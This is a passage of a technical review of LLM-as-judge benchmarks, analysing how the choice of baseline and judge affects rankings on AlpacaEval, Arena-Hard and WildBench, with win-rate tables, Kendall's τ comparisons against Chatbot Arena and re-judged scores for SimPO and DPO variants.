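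This calculation probably overstates the noise, because all 20 rankings use the same prompts and answers, so their errors are partly correlated. But it still means the headline figures of 20% and 61% can't be read as the effect of the baseline alone, since models half a point apart can't be expected to keep their order.

The example with Claude 3 Opus is also borderline. The four-point gap between 68% and 72% is about twice its standard error, and the researchers could choose it from a large matrix. They also reran the analysis using one of the four judgments, picked at random, instead of their average. In the matrix they print from that run, GPT-4 Turbo scores 70% against Opus, and the prediction is 69%. That matrix also contains a cycle among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus, but none of the three winning scores is above 52%. Over 50 such reruns, the deviation from Bradley–Terry between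 whole models was about a third higher than with the averages, so noise in the judge's verdicts clearly contributes to it.

Gemini Pro leads Claude 2 by eight points when the baseline is Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3 Sonnet and by one point when it is GPT-4 Turbo, but trails by three when it is Vicuna. This 11-point swing is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, even for a pair picked out of many. Claude 2 may do badly against its successors because they give similar answers with fewer faults, but the win rates alone can't confirm that.

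### Round robins and a cheaper tournament

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose dropping the baseline, using the full round robin and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to it. They compared the resulting ranking with a Chatbot Arena ranking from September 2024 that corrects for style. With length control in both methods, Kendall agreement rose from 82.1% for AlpacaEval to 86.3% for the round robin. Without length control, it rose from 63.2% to 68.4%.

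Among 20 models, switching from AlpacaEval's ranking to the round robin's reduced the number of reversed pairs from 17 to 13 with length control, and from 35 to 30 without it. Length control made a much bigger difference, removing 18 reversals from AlpacaEval's ranking and 17 from the round robin's.

In the published ranks, the four-pair gain comes from Qwen1.5-72B dropping below the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo passing Yi-Large, and Claude 2 passing Mistral Medium. In three of these four pairs, the models are only one or two rating points apart in the round robin, a win rate of about 50.3%, so a slightly different set of prompts could have undone most of the improvement.

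Some of the gain could also come from less noise, because this round robin compares each answer four times with each of 19 opponents, while AlpacaEval compares it once with one baseline. The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't affect the order, since every pair of models is compared equally often.

A round-robin ranking also depends on which models are included. In the example with S and W, A averages 60% over its three opponents and B averages 47%. If two more models like W joined, B's average would rise to 68% and overtake A's, although A would still beat B on 60% of prompts. In the final version of their paper, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single strength per model can't capture everything, but they consider it adequate here because cycles are rare. They suggest giving each model several dimensions of strength in future work.

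Xu and colleagues designed a tournament that needs fewer comparisons than a round robin. Called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), it works a little like a binary search. SWIM first compares a new model with a randomly chosen model from the ranking, on all the prompts. It then fits the models' strengths and compares the new model with the one closest in strength among those not yet tried. It repeats these two steps until it has compared the new model with about log₂(M) of the M ranked models.

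With 20 models already ranked, SWIM compares a new model with five opponents instead of 20. Ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings, against 190 for the round robin. When the researchers compared each method with the human ranking on random subsets of the models, without length control, SWIM did nearly as well as the round robin and better than AlpacaEval. It still needs five times as many comparisons per new model as a single baseline. Its uneven schedule also makes the ranking depend more on Bradley–Terry's assumption of a single scale.

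### Cycles in newer judges

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now old judges, and Xu and colleagues added a somewhat newer one, GPT-4o-mini, in the final version of their paper. On AlpacaEval, its verdicts fit no ranking for 3.4% to 4.0% of triples. On 200 prompts from Arena-Hard, the rate was 1% to 5.5%, similar to GPT-4 Turbo's 2% to 5% and well below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 17% to 28%. These tests again used groups of three models, so they don't show how much a full ranking by GPT-4o-mini would change with the baseline.

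Studies from 2026 find very few true cycles. Brocai and Becker had six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compare school texts and student essays in both orders. In all 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the share of triples that were cyclic rounded to 0.0%. Nearly all the failures of transitivity were triples with two ties and one winner, which made up 4% to 29% of all triples. In the summary comparisons by Zarei and colleagues, at most 1.7% of triples were cyclic once the researchers kept only verdicts that were the same in both orders, and four of the eight settings had no cycles.

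A judge's rate of intransitivity is also a poor predictor of how well it ranks. Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent judge that Brocai and Becker tested, was intransitive on 27% of triples from the school texts, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.4 nano. The two judges' rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

Other results look worse, partly because the studies count different things. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model. The study measures global consistency as the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a valid ranking, which may include ties. It counts the verdicts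 from the two answer orders separately, so every pair on which the judge contradicts itself adds at least one change, even without a cycle.

On the difficult questions in the same study, people contradicted themselves on 33% of pairs, or about five of the 15 pairs per question, and their verdicts needed 6.5 changes on average. Contradictions within a pair therefore accounted for at least five of those changes, leaving at most about 1.5 for failures of transitivity.

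Cycles can also affect many prompts even when the average violation rate is low. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar found average violation rates of only 0.8% to 4.1% on SummEval, a collection of summaries, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle. Each document has many triples in which a cycle can occur. Eight summaries of one document form 56 triples, so a 1% violation rate would produce at least one cycle in 43% of documents if the triples were independent. These cycles matter mainly to developers who use the verdicts to pick one answer per prompt.

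## Baseline against judge: Arena-Hard with 22 baselines and five judges

Xu and colleagues varied the baseline but used a single judge to compare all 20 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 models on Arena-Hard prompts, using each model in turn as the baseline, and repeated this with five judges. Their data can therefore show whether the baseline or the judge changes a ranking more.

### Arena-Hard's prompts and scoring

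In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. They grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics and used GPT-4 Turbo to count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge. After discarding weak prompts and topics, they drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. Most of these 500 prompts are technical problems. In their tests, prompts with more of the seven qualities were better at separating strong models from weak ones.

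The judge writes its own answer to the prompt before comparing the two systems' answers. It gives one of five verdicts: a clear or slight win for either system, or a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, so a system receives 1,000 verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that Arena-Hard counts a clear win as three wins, a slight win as one and a tie as half a win. A program fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results and converts each system's strength into a win rate against the baseline.

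The weights can move a system from below the baseline to above it. Suppose a system has 20 clear wins, 20 slight wins and 60 slight losses in 100 verdicts. Its plain win rate is 40%, but its weighted score is (3 × 20 + 20) / (3 × 20 + 20 + 60), or 57%. LMSYS wanted big losses to count more than small ones and found that the weighting helped to separate models.

Arena-Hard's default baseline and judge have both changed since the first version, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. That baseline ranked fourth of 36 models on the launch leaderboard. Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts, about half on coding and half on mathematics, plus 250 creative-writing prompts. Its official judge is Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. The baseline for the hard prompts is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges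 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a leaderboard on which the larger o3 ranks first and scores 86.8% against o3-mini.

### Twenty-two rankings from each judge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used all 750 prompts of version 2.0 and five judges with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120B and 20B), and Alibaba's Qwen3 (235B and 8B). The five round robins took 866,250 comparisons. That total allows each judge only one judgment for each pair of models on each prompt, so the judges did not see the answers in both orders. The researchers also reduced Arena-Hard's five possible verdicts to win, tie and loss, so they did not use its weights.

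They compared the ranking each baseline produced with the same judge's round-robin ranking and with Arena's human ranking from September 2025. The table shows six of the 22 baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. "Informative" is explained below.

| Baseline | Informative | τ with round robin | Reversed pairs | τ with people | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 | 51 |
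| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0% | 0.905 | 11 | 0.581 | 44 |
| Qwen3 235B | 57.6% | 0.844 | 18 | 0.571 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 | 58 |
| o3 | 45.5% | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 | 71 |

The round-robin counts are out of 231 pairs. The human figures convert to whole numbers of pairs only if the total is 210, so one model is apparently missing from that comparison.

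The strongest model, o3, is the worst baseline with all five judges, both in agreement with the round robin and in agreement with people. No baseline is best on both measures. Gemma 3 27B comes closest to the round robin but is only slightly above average in agreement with people. Qwen3 235B is third from last in agreement with the round robin and second best in agreement with people. With DeepSeek as judge, the full round robin has a τ of 0.495 with the human ranking, and six single baselines do better at less than a tenth of the cost.

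### Why extreme baselines lose information

A prompt helps to rank two systems only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. Suppose each of 21 systems either beats the baseline or loses to it, and k of them win. Then k(21 − k) of the 210 pairs get different verdicts. That is 52% of the pairs when ten systems win, 38% when five win and none when every system loses. Many prompts separate no pairs when the baseline is very strong, because every system loses, or very weak, because every system wins. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, no other model beats o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that two thirds of the judging budget is wasted.

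They call a prompt informative for a pair of systems if the two get different verdicts against the baseline, and define a baseline's informativeness as the share of informative prompts, averaged over all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness ranges from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini.

The formula behind the 45% compares all five verdicts, so two systems that both fail to beat o3 can still differ if one ties and the other loses, or if one loses narrowly and the other clearly. Counting only wins and losses, the figure could be at most about 17%, because two thirds of the prompts would separate no systems. The study's rankings ignore the strength of a loss, so they miss some of this information. Arena-Hard's own weights would use it, and o3 might then be a less harmful baseline.

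A developer can use informativeness to reject bad baselines, but not to choose between reasonable ones. The five baselines with informativeness below 56% all have a τ of 0.870 or less with the round robin. Informativeness accounts for 59% of the variance in τ across all 22 baselines, but only about 6% among the 17 above 56%.

Wasted prompts probably don't fully explain why o3 is a poor baseline. If they did, o3 should work about as well on 750 prompts as o3 Mini does on 560, since both would supply about 340 informative prompts per pair. By about 600 prompts, rankings from the average baseline agree with human rankings nearly as well as round-robin rankings do, but those from o3 are still far behind at 750. Few systems beat o3 on any prompt, so scores against it depend heavily on occasional excellent answers and on prompts where o3 does badly. That favours systems of uneven quality, as baseline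 S did in the AlpacaEval example.

Weak baselines distorted the rankings less on Arena-Hard. Llama 4 Maverick is near the bottom of DeepSeek's ranking, but using it as the baseline gives slightly better agreement with human rankings than the average baseline does under three of the five judges. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, however, the worst baseline was Falcon 40B, an old and weak model. Its τ with the round robin was 0.600, or 11 reversed pairs out of 55, while Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B each reversed only one. The distortion seems to depend on how far the baseline is from the systems it has to separate.

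### How many prompts it takes to separate two systems

Informativeness also affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Take two systems that get different verdicts on some prompts, and suppose the first does better on a share p of those. A sign test asks whether that share could plausibly be 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, the number of informative prompts must be about:

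n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a 55–45 split, this gives 617 informative prompts. Dividing by the informativeness gives a total of 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini as the baseline (61%) and 1,372 with o3 (45%). Arena-Hard has 750. The lost prompts, which the paper labels "ties", are those on which both systems got the same verdict against the baseline. That verdict may have been a win for both rather than a "tie".

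| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total at 61% | Total at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

By the same formula, the smallest split detectable with 750 prompts is about 56–44 with o3 Mini as the baseline and about 57–43 with o3. By this measure, a bad baseline raises the smallest detectable split by only about one percentage point. The comparison is rough because it assumes that two systems have the same split against every baseline, and changing the baseline can alter the split as well as the number of informative prompts.

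A test that uses the size of each difference needs fewer prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues simulated the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives more weight to prompts where one system won clearly and the other lost clearly than to prompts where they differed by one step. At the average informativeness of 54%, it needed 930 prompts to detect the small edge, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. A direct comparison of the two systems avoids the problem. 750 prompts are enough to detect a 55–45 split in the head-to-head verdicts if fewer than 18% are ties.

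### Which choice matters more

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge, and often more. The τ between a judge's round-robin ranking and the human ranking ranges from 0.333 (Qwen3 8B) to 0.514 (GPT-OSS 120B), a difference of 0.181, which the paper's text misprints as 1.81. For a given judge, the difference in τ with the human ranking between the best and worst baseline is 0.181 to 0.305 in the paper's summary, but 0.162 to 0.295 in its detailed results, which the next table uses.

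| Judge | Round robin | Average baseline | Standard deviation | Best baseline | Worst except o3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.062 | 0.590 | 0.429 | 0.305 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.057 | 0.581 | 0.381 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.048 | 0.505 | 0.352 | 0.295 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.066 | 0.495 | 0.324 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.042 | 0.419 | 0.286 | 0.257 |

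Standard deviations are a fairer comparison than these gaps, because the gap between the highest and lowest values tends to grow with the number of values. If all the values came from the same normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 22 baselines would be about 3.8 standard deviations apart on average, and the highest and lowest of five judges only 2.3. The standard deviation is about 0.07 across the judges and 0.04 to 0.07 across the baselines, so the judge matters at least as much as the baseline.

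The range across baselines also depends heavily on o3. Without it, the gap between the best and worst baselines shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.20, and GPT-OSS 120B agrees with people more with its worst remaining baseline (0.429) than Qwen3 8B does with its best (0.419). But with o3 as the baseline, GPT-OSS 120B falls to 0.305, below Qwen3 8B's average. A good judge therefore matters more than a well-chosen baseline, unless the baseline is as extreme as o3.

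Some of the remaining gap must be chance. Without o3, DeepSeek's baselines have a standard deviation of 0.045, which corresponds to fewer than five of the 210 pairs switching order. That many pairs could easily switch on a new set of prompts if the models in them have nearly equal win rates. If all 21 baselines were equally good and sampling noise had a standard deviation of 0.04, the best would still score about 0.15 above the worst, which is most of the gap that remains without o3. The study doesn't estimate this noise for individual baselines, so chance could explain more or less of the gap than this.

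The results are more consistent across judges than pure noise would be. Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 235B and QwQ 32B (another Alibaba model) are above-average baselines under all five judges, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is below average under all five. But the judges all evaluated the same answers to the same 750 prompts, so a lucky set of prompts would favour the same baselines under every judge. Ranking the baselines separately on two halves of the prompts would be a better test, which anyone can run because the researchers have released their judgments.

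A different set of models could also change which baselines do well. Lushtaku and colleagues resampled the 20 models in their own test and found wide 95% intervals for each judge's Spearman correlation with human rankings. Even the narrowest, for DeepSeek-V3.2, ran from 0.47 to 0.92. The poor result for o3 is more reliable than the order of the other baselines, because it is large, appears under every judge and has a plausible cause.

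### An earlier test of the benchmark's components

The judge effect also depends on which judges a study includes. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 systems with 12 judges, varying the prompts, the verdict format and how verdicts were combined. On Arena-Hard's first set of prompts, the judges' Spearman correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.28 for two small models to 0.94 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found a range from 0.71 to 0.95 even among four much stronger judges. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues had included a judge as weak as Gao's worst, the choice of judge would have looked far more important than the choice of baseline.

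Gao and colleagues found that replacing the round robin with a single baseline reduced agreement with the human ranking only slightly, if at all. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and simple win-or-lose verdicts, the round robin had a τ of 0.843 with the human ranking. Using only the March 2023 GPT-4 as the baseline gave 0.817, or two more reversed pairs out of 153. With GPT-4o as the judge, the single baseline gave slightly better agreement than the round robin. The March 2023 GPT-4 was strong at the time but not extreme, since several newer models beat it and many others won between 20% and 50% of their comparisons with it.

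Asking judges for five-level verdicts instead of a simple winner lowered their agreement with people in almost every setting. With the GPT-4 baseline and a Bradley–Terry fit, τ fell from 0.817 to 0.778 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.765 to 0.673 for Llama 3.1 70B. The drop was larger when Gao and colleagues ranked systems by their share of wins, where τ for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.804 to 0.621. Their formula for that share appears to give no credit for a tie, which may explain part of the difference. They suggest that weaker judges struggle with the more complex instructions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked open models for five-level verdicts and then ignored how strong each preference was, so their judges may have lost accuracy for no benefit.

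Gao's results also help explain why the τ between the judges' rankings and human rankings is only about 0.5 in the 22-model study, whereas Li and colleagues reported 0.80 for 20 models in 2024. Agreement fell sharply when Gao and colleagues counted only pairs of systems with similar human ratings. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, it fell by 25 points for pairs within about 40 Arena points of each other, and many of the 22 newer models are probably that close. Style is another likely cause, because Arena's default ranking in September 2025 corrected for it and the judges' rankings did not.

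Gao and colleagues recommend using a fixed number of judgments on more prompts rather than on more comparisons per prompt. This favours a single baseline over several. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen baselines brings the ranking closer to the round robin, but that the choice of the first baseline matters more. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, starting with a random baseline gives an average τ of 0.92, while starting with the strongest model gives 0.82.

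### Choosing a baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against an outside baseline whenever there is a natural comparison. A paper that proposes a new training method should compare it directly with the method it is meant to improve on, and a paper that proposes a more efficient variant should compare it with the full version. Neither paper should draw conclusions about pairs it did not compare. A baseline makes sense when a leaderboard ranks four or more systems. The baseline should then be a model of middling strength, and the leaderboard should report the baseline's informativeness.

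Developers can estimate how informative a candidate baseline is from a small sample. Estimates from ten prompts and at least three systems correlated at 0.86 or more with the values from all 750 prompts. The strongest and weakest models were always among the three least informative baselines.

Arena-Hard's current baseline, o3 Mini, is already a good choice by this standard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it is the most informative of the 22 baselines, and the ranking it produces reverses only six pairs relative to the round robin. The criticism applies better to AlpacaEval as it stood in March 2024, when its baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, was also the top-ranked system.

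The advice has limits, several of which Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge. They used no commercial judges, assumed roughly transitive preferences, and used a round robin that agrees only moderately with people as their standard. The main practical difficulty is that "middling" depends on the systems being ranked. A baseline has to be about as strong as the leading models to separate them, so it becomes too weak as better models arrive. Replacing it means judging every system again, and the new win rates are not comparable with the old ones.

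## Small gains between methods: AlpacaEval and WildBench checked against human rankings

Papers on training methods often report gains of a point or two. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), for example, gives AlpacaEval scores for two variants of DPO. With Llama 3 as the starting model, γ-DPO beat DPO by 1.0 point on the length-controlled win rate, and β-DPO beat γ-DPO by 0.4. With Mistral, γ-DPO beat DPO by 1.3 points and beat β-DPO by 0.5. All these gaps are smaller than the standard error of a difference between two AlpacaEval scores, which is roughly 1.7 points.

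In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) asked whether ranking methods by such small gaps means anything. They estimate that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO, report results only from AlpacaEval. The case for trusting AlpacaEval rests on its agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which was measured on dozens of chatbots, most of them far apart in quality. Applying two training methods to the same model usually produces models that are much closer in quality.

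### Agreement on close pairs

The test comes from research on summarisation. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) proposed measuring a metric's agreement with people only on pairs of systems whose scores differ by the small amounts typical in practice. On such pairs, the correlation between human judgments and ROUGE, a metric based on word overlap, was near zero.

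Xu, Gaur and colleagues did the same for chatbot benchmarks. They discarded every pair of chatbots whose benchmark scores differed by more than a chosen margin, then compared the order of the remaining pairs with Arena's:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs that the benchmark and Arena put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T and U count the pairs that are tied in one of the two rankings. Without ties, this is the usual τ.

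| Benchmark | All pairs | Under 1 point | Under 2 | Under 5 | Under 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.280 | 0.196 | 0.517 | 0.730 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.815 | 0.116 | 0.319 | 0.616 | 0.763 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.000 | 0.207 | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| WildBench | 0.824 | – | – | – | 0.440 |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval reverses the human ranking for about 7% of all pairs, but for 40% of pairs less than two points apart, where guessing would reverse 50%. For Arena-Hard, the share rises from 11% of all pairs to 40% of close ones. WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, has too few close pairs to measure agreement at the smaller margins. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, so the paper treats half a point as a typical gain, and τ at that margin is 0.349.

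Xu, Gaur and colleagues conclude that improvements this small are not meaningful, and they recommend that benchmark developers report agreement on close pairs. But their figures for the smallest margins are unreliable. MixEval-Hard, another benchmark in the study, has a τ of exactly −1 for gaps under 0.3 points, which would mean it reversed every pair. That is plausible only if there were very few such pairs.

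### Sampling error and close votes

Narrowing the range lowers any correlation, even an excellent judge's. Suppose a judge would rank all chatbots exactly as people do if it had unlimited prompts. With 805 prompts and a standard error of 1.7 points, an observed gap of one point would have the right sign only 72% of the time. Averaged over gaps from zero to two points, this gives a τ of about 0.42. Both chatbots answer the same prompts, so some of the error may cancel. The standard error might then be 1.2 points and τ about 0.55. Sampling error alone could therefore explain half to two thirds of the fall from 0.869 to 0.196.

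Removing only the weakest systems has a much smaller effect. In a study of search engines, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) found that dropping the bottom 15 of 75 systems lowered τ slightly, to 0.84. Most of the remaining pairs were still easy to order.

The human ranking is also uncertain for close pairs. *The Progress Illusion* lists the raw AlpacaEval win rates and Arena scores of 20 chatbots. Fifteen pairs of these chatbots have win rates less than two points apart. Arena ranks ten of these pairs in the same order as AlpacaEval and five in the opposite order. In all five reversed pairs, the Arena scores differ by 4 to 11 points, which means voters would prefer the chatbot with the higher Arena score less than 52% of the time. AlpacaEval and Arena agree on all eight of the close pairs whose Arena scores differ by more than 11 points.

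Small gaps in Arena scores can easily change sign from one set of scores to another. In the scores used in this study, Starling-7B-beta is five points above Mixtral 8x7B, but in another 2024 set, published with WildBench, Mixtral is three points ahead.

Win-rate gaps of two to five points are much more reliable than smaller ones, and 31 of the 32 such pairs in the same list match Arena's order. Agreement is probably somewhat lower across the full set of chatbots, since its τ of 0.616 for all gaps under five points means that about a fifth of those pairs are reversed.

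The evidence on close pairs shows mainly that a lead of under two points carries little information, not that the judge and the voters have clearly different preferences. These pairs are also chatbots from different developers that happen to have similar scores. Two methods trained from the same base model may give more similar answers, which would reduce the sampling error in the difference between their scores. But a habit such as writing longer answers could then account for more of that difference.

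### Human votes against one opponent

Xu, Gaur and colleagues also tested how much a single baseline distorts a ranking when people are the judges. They took about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models and ranked the models by their win rates against one opponent. They did this for each of the ten opponents with the most votes.

Agreement with Arena's official ranking was poor whichever model served as the baseline. It was highest with Claude Instant 1 (τ = 0.583) and lowest with GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's own baseline (τ = 0.399). Xu, Gaur and colleagues take this as evidence that a single baseline is a poor choice even with human judges.

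The comparison is unfair to the single baseline because Arena's official ranking uses far more votes. The ten opponents had between 3,448 and 7,387 battles each. If these were spread evenly over the 63 other models, each win rate would be based on 55 to 117 battles and have a standard error of 5 to 7 points. A fairer test would fit a Bradley–Terry model to an equally small sample of votes between all the models.

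GPT-4 Turbo had the most battles of the ten, though, so a lack of votes can't explain why it did worst. Its strength is a better explanation. When Xu, Gaur and colleagues divided the models into quarters by Arena score, GPT-4 Turbo was the best opponent for ordering the top quarter and the worst for the other three. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same problem with o3 on Arena-Hard, but here the verdicts came from humans.

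### Twenty baselines for AlpacaEval

The study's largest experiment reran AlpacaEval on 46 chatbots with 20 baselines, which took about 740,000 judgments. Over all pairs, τ with the Arena ranking ranged from 0.673 with ChatGLM2-6B as the baseline to 0.795 with Yi-34B. Using ChatGLM2-6B instead of Yi-34B therefore reversed about 63 more of the 1,035 pairs relative to Arena.

Most of the range comes from a few baselines. ChatGLM2-6B is the weakest of the 20, more than 100 Arena points below the next weakest. Seventeen of the baselines have a τ between 0.723 and 0.771, so switching among them changes the number of reversed pairs by at most about 25.

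Win rates did not order close pairs reliably, whichever quarter of the Arena ranking the baselines came from. For win-rate gaps under two points, the average τ ranged from −0.006 to 0.136. Baselines from the weakest quarter gave the highest figure, but many chatbots score near the top against a weak baseline, where a two-point gap can reflect a large difference in strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, moving from 50% to 52% takes about 14 Arena points, while moving from 95% to 97% takes about 92.

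Xu, Gaur and colleagues then tried mixing baselines without increasing the number of comparisons. For each prompt, they drew one baseline at random from chosen quarters of the ranking, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. Overall τ was 0.672 to 0.717, slightly below the averages of 0.705 to 0.752 for single baselines. For gaps under two points, τ was at most 0.08.

### WildBench's three baselines

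*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) had already used several baselines. It contains 1,024 difficult tasks selected from over a million conversations between users and chatbots. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, uses a checklist of five to ten questions written for each task, such as whether an essay has the 1,200 words the user asked for. It then gives one of five verdicts, worth +1 for a much better answer, +0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for a slightly worse one and −1 for a much worse one.

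WildBench compares each system with GPT-4 Turbo (strong), Claude 3 Haiku (middling) and Llama 2 70B (weak). The system's final reward is its average reward across the three comparisons, multiplied by 100.

WildBench also has a length rule that turns a slight win into a tie if the better answer is longer by more than K characters. Clear wins still count in full. With K at 500, a slightly better answer that is 600 characters longer earns 0 instead of +0.5. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this rule changes individual verdicts. Readers can set K on the leaderboard, so people with different tastes can see different rankings.

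The rule had little effect on agreement with human rankings. Lin and colleagues found that a K of 500 worked best, but across the 14 models they compared, τ with Arena was 0.912 with or without the rule, which means that 4 of the 91 model pairs were ranked in the opposite order.

*The Progress Illusion* breaks WildBench's scores down by baseline for 21 systems. The table shows the rewards of the top eight, with ranks in brackets:

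| System | vs GPT-4 Turbo | vs Claude 3 Haiku | vs Llama 2 70B | Average | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (1) | 43.3 (1) | 52.5 (1) | 32.5 (1) | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.3 (2) | 39.1 (3) | 48.0 (4) | 28.6 (3) | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −4.3 (3) | 37.8 (4) | 51.3 (2) | 28.3 (4) | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.4 (4) | 40.9 (2) | 50.2 (3) | 28.9 (2) | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −11.3 (5) | 27.2 (7) | 40.1 (8) | 18.7 (6) | 5 |
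| Yi-1.5-34B | −17.3 (6) | 24.8 (8) | 40.6 (7) | 16.0 (8) | 10= |
| Llama 3 70B | −18.4 (7) | 30.1 (5) | 45.8 (5) | 19.1 (5) | 7 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | −21.0 (8) | 28.9 (6) | 42.6 (6) | 16.8 (7) | 6 |

Both Gemini models lose places as the baseline gets weaker. Gemini 1.5 Pro goes from second to third to fourth, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from fifth to seventh to eighth. Llama 3 70B trails Flash by seven points when the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo but leads by almost six when the baseline is Llama 2 70B. Across all 21 systems the changes are modest. Switching between any two baselines reverses the order of 6 to 10 of the 210 pairs.

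Averaging the baselines seems to help most with close pairs. For rewards less than two points apart, τ with Arena is −0.333 against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, 0.000 against Claude 3 Haiku and −0.429 against Llama 2 70B, but 0.455 for the average of the three. Xu, Gaur and colleagues conclude that combining baselines makes up for the weaknesses of each.

So few pairs give only weak support for that conclusion. The 0.455 comes from 11 pairs, of which WildBench orders eight correctly. Random guessing would get at least eight right about 11% of the time. The single baselines have nine, six and seven pairs, most of them already among the 11. The margin is also smaller than it looks, because WildBench rewards run from −100 to 100, so a two-point difference is about one percentage point of win rate.

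Averaging over three baselines also triples the number of judgments, which reduces noise whichever baselines are used. Mixing baselines without adding judgments did not help AlpacaEval, so the extra judgments may account for much of WildBench's gain. Not all of WildBench's remaining mistakes are near-ties. It puts Starling-7B-beta slightly above Llama 3 8B, but Arena voters rate Starling 33 points lower.

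A lead much larger than two points can also depend on the benchmark. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model during training and averages over answer length. On AlpacaEval, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, ten points above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. On WildBench, the 70B model leads by seven points. Lin and colleagues attribute this reversal to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its judging prompt. The 70B model's lead also depends on the baseline. It is 3.5 points against GPT-4 Turbo and 13 against Claude 3 Haiku.

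### Re-judging the SimPO models

*SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, provides a more direct test for training methods. The team trained one Llama 3 8B model on example answers, applied SimPO and several rival methods to it, and released the resulting models. Two later papers rescored nine of these models with a different judge, GPT-4.1. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, chose it to save money. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, used it because they no longer had access to the original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was also AlpacaEval 2's baseline. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as that version's shutdown date.

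The table shows the original and new scores, in percent. "Start" is the model before preference training, and the methods other than SimPO are DPO and its alternatives.

| Method | Arena-Hard, original | Arena-Hard, Qu | Arena-Hard, Pang | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, Pang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 6.77 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 5.89 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | 18.9 | 17.6 | 6.92 |
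| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 9.37 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 4.27 |
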